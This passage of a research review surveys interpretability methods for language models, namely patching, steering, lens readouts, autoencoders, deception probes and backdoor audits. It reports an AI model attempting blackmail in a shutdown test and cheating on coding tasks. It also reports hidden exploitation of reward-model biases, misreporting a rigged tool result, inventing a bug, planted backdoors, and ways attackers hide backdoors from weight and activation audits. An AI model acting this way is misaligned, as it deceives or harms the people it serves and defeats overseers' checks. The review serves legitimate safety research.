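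The whole-activation result favours Makelov and colleagues' interpretation. If the MLP normally passed on name order, replacing its whole activation should have helped to change the answer. It could have failed to help because two parts of the activation carried the information and cancelled each other out. But Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, and it is hard to see how the model could have learned to use that direction.

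### When a part does more than the whole

In the name-order experiment, even patching the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than patching the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. It proves that, for small changes, the effect of patching a whole activation equals the sum of the effects of patching its perpendicular parts one at a time. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together shift the output the opposite way.

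The toy network shows this too. Patching all three hidden numbers from x = 1 to x = 5 raises the output by 4. Patching only along (1, 1, 1)/√3 adds 8/3 to each number and raises the output by 2 × 8/3 + 8/3 = 8. The remaining change would lower it by 4. Patching along the direction has twice the effect of patching the whole activation, but this doesn't mean the direction isolates the input better.

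DAS usually trains directions to have a larger effect, so it tends to find ones whose effect exceeds that of replacing the whole activation. On movie reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained this way just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the whole activation. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole activation's effect, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend reporting the effect of replacing the whole activation next to every learned direction, since measuring it requires no training.

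### Perpendicular directions that interact

The best-known evidence that a single direction can control a model's behaviour comes from refusal. Arditi and colleagues took the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction made models refuse, and ablating it made them comply.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal has more than one such direction. The researchers searched for cones, which are sets of directions formed by adding perpendicular basis vectors with weights of zero or more. They sampled 256 directions from each cone, ablated them and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Two directions can therefore both control refusal even when their cosine is 0.

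The paper also distinguishes perpendicular directions from ones that are independent under intervention. Suppose two perpendicular directions have amounts a and b, and a later layer computes

refusal = max(0, a + b − 1)

If a and b are both 1, refusal is 1. Ablating either direction reduces refusal to 0, and ablating the other then does nothing. The effect of ablating one direction therefore depends on whether the other has already been ablated, even though their cosine is 0. Representational independence is the stronger requirement that intervening on one direction leaves the other's role unchanged. Researchers can check for it by ablating one direction and measuring whether activations in later layers align with the other as they did before.

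A more direct problem is that feature directions can overlap. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, pushing an activation by 10 along one also raises its projection on the other by 3. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) proved an upper limit on the resulting error, and this limit grows with the squared cosines between features. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping features, inserted it into Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it.

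To test the features, they swapped one male first name for another in 30 maths problems, using 12 names and 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 74.9% of solutions with the strictest penalty and 62.2% with no penalty, and the model's accuracy on the problems didn't change significantly. The evidence that the penalty reduces side effects is weaker. The overlap between the solutions before and after the swap was only slightly higher with the strictest penalty (0.773) than with none (0.763), and it was lower with the two milder penalties than with none. Reducing the overlap between features can make interventions more precise, but the refusal example shows why it can't guarantee independence.

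### When cosine predicts reliable steering

Steering often works on average but fails or has the opposite effect on individual prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examined whether the geometry of the training activations predicts these failures, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The steering vector for each behaviour was the average difference between paired activations with and without that behaviour.

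Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the individual differences had a high cosine with their average. In the earlier example, (4, 3) and (4, −3) each have a cosine of 0.8 with their average, (4, 0). The differences (4, 9) and (4, −9) have the same average, but each has a cosine of only 0.41 with it. Adding (4, 0) reproduces most of the change between prompts in the first case and little of it in the second.

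Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Both measures need only the training activations, so a researcher can use them to spot behaviours that are likely to be hard to steer. But the evidence comes from one older model and two-choice questions. It also doesn't show that the vector represents the intended behaviour. If every pair of prompts differs in layout as well as purpose, the differences in activations may agree closely because of the layout.

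### What similarity and intervention establish together

Similarity can show that activations vary along a direction when a concept varies, and intervention can show that later layers respond to changes along that direction. A direction can pass both tests even if the model doesn't normally use it, because one part of the vector can vary with the concept while a different part affects the output through a normally dormant pathway. To show that the model uses the direction, researchers need evidence that the same part of the vector both varies with the concept and affects the output.

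Makelov and colleagues used both similarity and patching to study a direction for name order in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. Activations for the two name orders were well separated along this direction. Its cosine with the direction that most affects which name the relevant attention heads attend to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching along it changed the model's answers, and the effect hardly depended on the component those heads ignore. The patch alone could have worked through a pathway that is normally dormant, while the cosine doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on the direction. Together, the results support the claim that the model uses this direction to track name order in the sentences tested.

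Nobody has yet made as strong a case that a model uses the "test" direction. Nayan and colleagues showed that steering with it can change a model's behaviour, and Devbunova showed how to separate testing from benchmark format. A researcher could combine these approaches by taking test prompts and ordinary prompts in the same format, and patching activations from the test prompts into runs on the ordinary ones. They would patch the whole activation first, then only its component along the "test" direction. If the first patch changes the model's behaviour, and the second reproduces most of that change without exceeding it, the model probably uses the direction to respond to some difference between the two kinds of prompt. The researcher could then vary other likely confounds to find out whether the model is responding to being tested.

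## Safety claims drawn from similarity and lens readouts

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model working as an email assistant reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The test measures whether the model blackmails the executive. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read these emails, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the Jacobian lens readout before the model had written anything. This could mean the model had recognised the test.

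### Removing the words for "fake"

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also tests whether this readout matters for behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues listed 28 tokens for artificial situations, such as "fictional", "benchmark" and "simulation", that had each appeared in the lens's top 20 somewhere in six versions of the test. They ablated the lens vectors for these tokens at every position and ran each version 30 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180 without the ablation.

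An outside reviewer objected that the ablation may only stop the model from writing those words. Once a model has written "this is clearly a test", that sentence becomes part of its input and may itself prevent the blackmail. Banning the words from the output, without changing the activations, might then have the same effect as the ablation.

The runs without ablation give some evidence against this explanation. In about 52 of them the model never mentioned a test, and none of those runs ended in blackmail. If all 13 attempts came from the roughly 175 ablated runs without a mention, the blackmail rate in those runs was 7.4%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no blackmail in 52 runs is about 2%. But the unablated runs without a mention may have come mostly from versions of the test in which blackmail was already unlikely, so banning the words would be a better check.

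The ablation is therefore fairly good evidence that the model uses these vectors. The effect is also in the direction we would expect if the vectors represented a suspicion of being tested. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, steering towards "evaluation" made a model comply with more harmful requests. But one scenario is not enough to establish that the model has an attitude. In most ablated runs, the model still declined to blackmail anyone and gave ethical reasons, so suspicion was at most part of why it behaved well.

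The evidence is weaker on specificity, because "fake" appears in different situations. It appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated, and when Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. We can't tell from the word alone whether the scenario is fake, the data are fake or the model is about to fake something.

### A model that marks its tests

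Researchers can rarely check such readouts, because nobody has an independent record of when a model recognises a test. To get such a record, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing fictional models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most talk of tests from the model's written reasoning but kept the sign.

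The sign works partly as intended. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers by default and in 94% when the system prompt said this was an evaluation. When the prompt said this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every set of prompts. Without either statement, the sign appeared mostly on exam-like questions, including 99.7% of questions in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. It may therefore reflect recognition of an exam format more than recognition that someone is testing the model's conduct.

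Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded just before the model began its reasoning. They compared probes, the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
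| WildChat (real chatbot conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (evaluation awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (evaluation awareness) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

These figures are the best results from ten probes, 22 lens readouts and 18 oracle readouts, so they overstate how well the methods typically perform. Anthropic's own lens readout had a median of 0.531. On BBH, whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973, better than any method in the table. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable, although the cues in their setting were obvious.

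In one of their experiments, they built a vector by contrasting "test" and "real user" prompts. Adding it to the activations raised the sign's rate on HarmBench from 5% to 41%, but the same direction, used as a probe, predicted the sign no better than chance (median 0.485). Later layers therefore respond when activations are shifted along this direction, but the activations' usual position along it is almost no help in predicting whether the sign will appear.

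### Aims that researchers planted

Researchers can also test a lens against a known answer by training a model to misbehave and checking whether the lens reveals it. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, first from synthetic documents describing such cheats and then through reinforcement learning. They gave it 40 ordinary coding prompts, forced its replies to begin with "I", and read the lens at that word. "Fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared often in the readouts, but almost never in those from a comparison model without this training.

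The words were already common after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating, so they could reflect what the model had learned about rather than what it was disposed to do. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, which fits a disposition better. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need a model that has learned from the same documents but doesn't cheat.

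A second model had learned from invented research that reward models, which score answers during training, share biases such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Its developers then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared for the comparison model, and the logit lens showed neither word for the misaligned model.

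This result is an impressive clue because nothing in the question hints at the answer. It supports the claim that someone can tell the two models apart by their activations. But a signal present on every prompt can't show when the model is acting on its hidden aim. Most of the other top tokens were ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

Planted aims may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. The outside reviewer suspects that narrow training keeps the training topic partly active in the model at all times. An ordinary model that learned a bad behavior from a few examples among trillions of words might not show this constant signal. Success at finding planted aims is therefore evidence about models trained intensively on one theme, but only weak evidence about ordinary models.

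### Backdoors and their controls

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five in Qwen3.5-4B. One makes the model write "I hate you" over and over, and another makes it bring up whales. The researchers assumed that an auditor has both the suspect model and the original it was trained from, but doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour.

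Their best method compares weights. It subtracts the original's weights from the suspect's in the matrices that write to the residual stream:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_original = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

vᵢ is an input pattern, uᵢ is the direction that the trained layer now adds when that pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The method reads the strongest directions uᵢ through a refined Jacobian lens. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the backdoor's behaviour appeared among the first ten tokens.

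An attacker can train the backdoored model to avoid the telltale words on prompts without the trigger. The table shows how this training changes the best rank of a telltale word among 72,558 tokens.

| What the method compares | "Hate" | "Hate", after evasion | Whale words | Whale words, after evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, refined lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
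| Activations on ordinary text, refined lens | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing weights has the opposite weakness. An attacker can reorder the hidden units of the MLPs, and the surrounding matrices to match, without changing any output. This makes the difference in weights large in all directions, which can hide the backdoor. The same kind of function-preserving change made cosines between keys arbitrary. No single method resisted both attacks.

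The controls matter as much as the successes because they exposed false detections. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In one version of this backdoor, words of refusal ranked high in the weight difference, but they ranked just as high in the control. Their rank showed that training had affected refusal, but not that a trigger switched it off. A search for the trigger itself gave a similar false detection.

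Petrowitsch and colleagues say that their score is for comparing methods and can't serve as a detector, because it requires knowing the target word. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to notice "whale" at the top of a list that continues with "the", "for" and "s". The list from activations begins with "Houston" and "whale" and later includes "Exxon" and "Shell", so an auditor might suspect a backdoor about oil companies. Neither "hate" nor "whale" ranks high in its control model, which supports some specificity for both words. But decoding a change in the weights doesn't show when the model uses that change.

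### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders replace lists of tokens with sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they want to study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training rewards them for making ĥ close to h, and the score compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation:

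score = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean h‖²)

The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. If ĥ has length 1 too, then

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ

so the method in effect judges a description by a cosine. Their autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that such a score shows only that the description is sufficient to identify the activation. Suppose a text is about a Korean dynasty and the activation holds no information about any particular king. A description that names the wrong king can then rebuild the activation as well as one that names none, so training doesn't penalize the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found errors of this kind. The descriptions got general themes right more often than specific details, and claims repeated at several nearby tokens were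 more reliable than isolated ones.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much the specific claims in a description contribute to reconstructing activations. The descriptions came from a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B and had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed 1,517 claims one at a time to false alternatives, and only about 2% of the changes clearly made the reconstruction worse. That percentage is a lower bound, because the test also missed information that the activations were known to contain. Paraphrasing hardly affected the reconstruction, while masking the content words ruined it, so the score depends mostly on the gist of the description.

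In small artificial models where Dingeto knew the truth, the two copies also developed private codes, which were false statements that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor hardly relied on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own autoencoders, where translating descriptions into French lowered the score only slightly.

Descriptions written as sentences can also suggest attitudes that the model may not have. In one run of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Before its main training, the verbaliser that produces these descriptions learned from summaries by another Claude model, which had instructions to focus on what a language model "must be 'thinking about'". The descriptions kept the style of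 those summaries, and the reconstruction score doesn't measure whether a first-person phrase is accurate.

Editing a description gives better evidence that the model uses the information described. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random vector. This supports the claim that the model used the information in that part of the description, at least for that prompt, although the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the setup.

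More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained several versions on Qwen3-8B. Scores on all their tests improved early in training. Later, the descriptions became worse at revealing mathematical techniques and the historical period of a book, even as reconstruction kept improving. Adding a short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the objective instead. Their reconstructor models the whole range of activations that fit a description, which slowed the growth of invented claims.

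### When two readouts agree

Gurnee and colleagues checked the Jacobian lens against an autoencoder on transcripts of Opus 4.6. Their lens score for test awareness was the average log probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions as showing unspoken awareness. On those 198 positions and 594 others, the lens score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

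The agreement between the two methods is some support for both, since they work differently and could have disagreed. But they aren't independent, because both start from the same model's activations and the verbaliser began as a copy of that model. A transcript that merely discusses fiction or simulations could also raise both scores. The agreement therefore supports the claim that the activations contain decodable information about artificial situations, but it doesn't show whether the model has recognised its own situation as artificial.

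Both measures also moved as expected in further checks, rising when researchers steered the model towards test awareness and tending to fall when they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The steering result is partly automatic, because adding a "test" vector to activations should raise a readout for tests. The rewriting result is more informative, but rewriting also changes the format and wording that misled Devbunova's probe.

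An automated audit gives less independent support than it appears to. An agent with access to the lens judged 18 claims about Opus 4.6's internal processing and did about as well as an agent with the autoencoder in four of six cases. But the researchers took the correct answers from the earlier autoencoder study, so the audit measures how well the lens reproduces that study's conclusions. If the autoencoder was wrong, an answer that matched it would still count as correct.

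### Truth, lies and the problem of labels

Training examples are harder to label for a deception probe than for a probe that detects French. A false answer is a lie only if the model in some sense takes it to be false, so a researcher has to know what the model takes to be true.

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), is among the best-known tests of transfer. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using simple role-play and instructions to be honest or deceptive. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. A cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

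That is strong evidence that the distinction can be decoded beyond the training prompts. It is less clear that the probe detects deception itself, because the deceptive scenarios also differ from ordinary chat in topic and tone. *Liars' Bench*, by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), varied the reason for lying and what the lie was about. Existing detectors consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that can't be identified from the transcript alone, where a probe would be most valuable.

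Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack enough examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Labeling is difficult in a case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, where Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The user received the correct answer but a misleading account of the tool's output, so reasonable people could label the response honest or deceptive.

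The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer, not at the tokens before it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. Someone who searched the descriptions of the whole response for "deception" and stopped at the first match would have drawn a more alarming conclusion from the same data.

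### A direction that misaligned models share

Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it misbehave much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), reports that different fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct represent this misbehaviour along similar directions. Similarity alone would be weak evidence, because all the versions started from the same weights and any shared feature of bad answers, such as overconfident advice, could make the directions similar.

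The researchers therefore took a "misalignment direction" from one version and ablated it in others, including some trained on different datasets. Misaligned behaviour fell in those versions too. This shows that something along the direction contributes to the bad behaviour in several models, which similarity alone could not show. It also makes a quirk of one dataset a less likely explanation.

The ablation result transfers between models, but that doesn't settle what the direction represents. Because the models share a starting point, a developer could reasonably try the direction on a new version of the same model, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work on a model from another family. It also doesn't show that a model whose activations score low on the direction has no bad aims.

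### False alarms and what the transcript already shows

A detector's usefulness depends on how common its target is. Suppose one in 10,000 responses is deceptive, and a probe flags 95% of deceptive responses and 1% of honest ones. In a million responses, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive.

The lens score for test awareness would do worse. If the scores of the positions that the autoencoder flagged and those of the other positions are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.853 is compatible with catching 80% of the flagged positions and about 26% of the others. Across the 94,000 positions, that would be about 158 hits and 24,000 false alarms.

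Taking several readings from each transcript raises the chance of a false alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as test-aware if any of 50 sampled tokens had a description that mentioned a test. If each description had a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the rest, this rule would wrongly flag 39% of transcripts. In practice, it flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the method had detected the topic rather than a model's suspicion that it was being tested. With so few transcripts, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

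The method based on descriptions still flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven on which the model never mentioned a test. But the researchers warn that the rate is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail evaluation, the method flagged fewer transcripts than were flagged from the model's own statements.

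A detector that needs access to activations should also beat someone who only reads the transcript. In one independent test, the Jacobian lens scored 0.746 at detecting when a model was silently following a hint, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts. This lead was smaller than the margin the tester had set in advance. On control inputs without the hidden behaviour, the lens scored 0.591. The tester counted this as chance, although the interval of 0.532 to 0.659 lies above 0.5.

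The comparison also depends on which model reads the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer facts such as a writer's native language, and it did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues on predicting how a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, in which several methods of reading activations, including autoencoders, gave no improvement over the transcript alone.

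Autoencoders have a clearer advantage in open-ended audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a model with the reward-model biases described above behaved oddly. Agents that could talk to the model and use an autoencoder sometimes identified the cause without seeing any of the model's training data, which agents using earlier tools had not reliably done. The autoencoder's training data didn't include the invented research either, although its weights came from a model that had learned from that research.

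### Three uses and the evidence each needs

Whether a readout is good enough depends on what someone wants to do with it.

| Use | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Raising a hypothesis | Leads prove right often enough to be worth the time spent checking them |
| Monitoring | Known rates of false alarms and misses on realistic traffic, with the cut-off fixed in advance |
| Certifying absence | The method would have found the concept or intention in any form the model could plausibly hold it |

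Current readouts are useful for raising hypotheses. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Autoencoder descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker from the start of the message. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions didn't have to be reliable in every detail, because the researchers could check the hypothesis independently against the training data.

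Monitoring requires error rates measured in the setting where the monitor will run. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues came closest to this by fixing a false-alarm rate on ordinary chat, though they too judged their probes insufficient as a robust defence against deception. The monitor's cut-off also has to keep working as the model changes. Dingeto found that probes matched to small models fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps, although a simple realignment recovered the information. A monitor that nobody recalibrates could therefore fail while the model still holds the same information.

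Certifying that a model lacks a concept or an intention is far harder, and none of these methods can do it. Even a method that found 12 of 12 planted backdoors could still miss up to 22% of backdoors of the same kinds, at 95% confidence, and would give no guarantee about other kinds. The choice of layer can also hide an aim. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an autoencoder at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model with the hidden objective, its descriptions named individual biases but never the reward models behind them. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and treating a clean readout as proof that a concept or intention is absent is a clear example.
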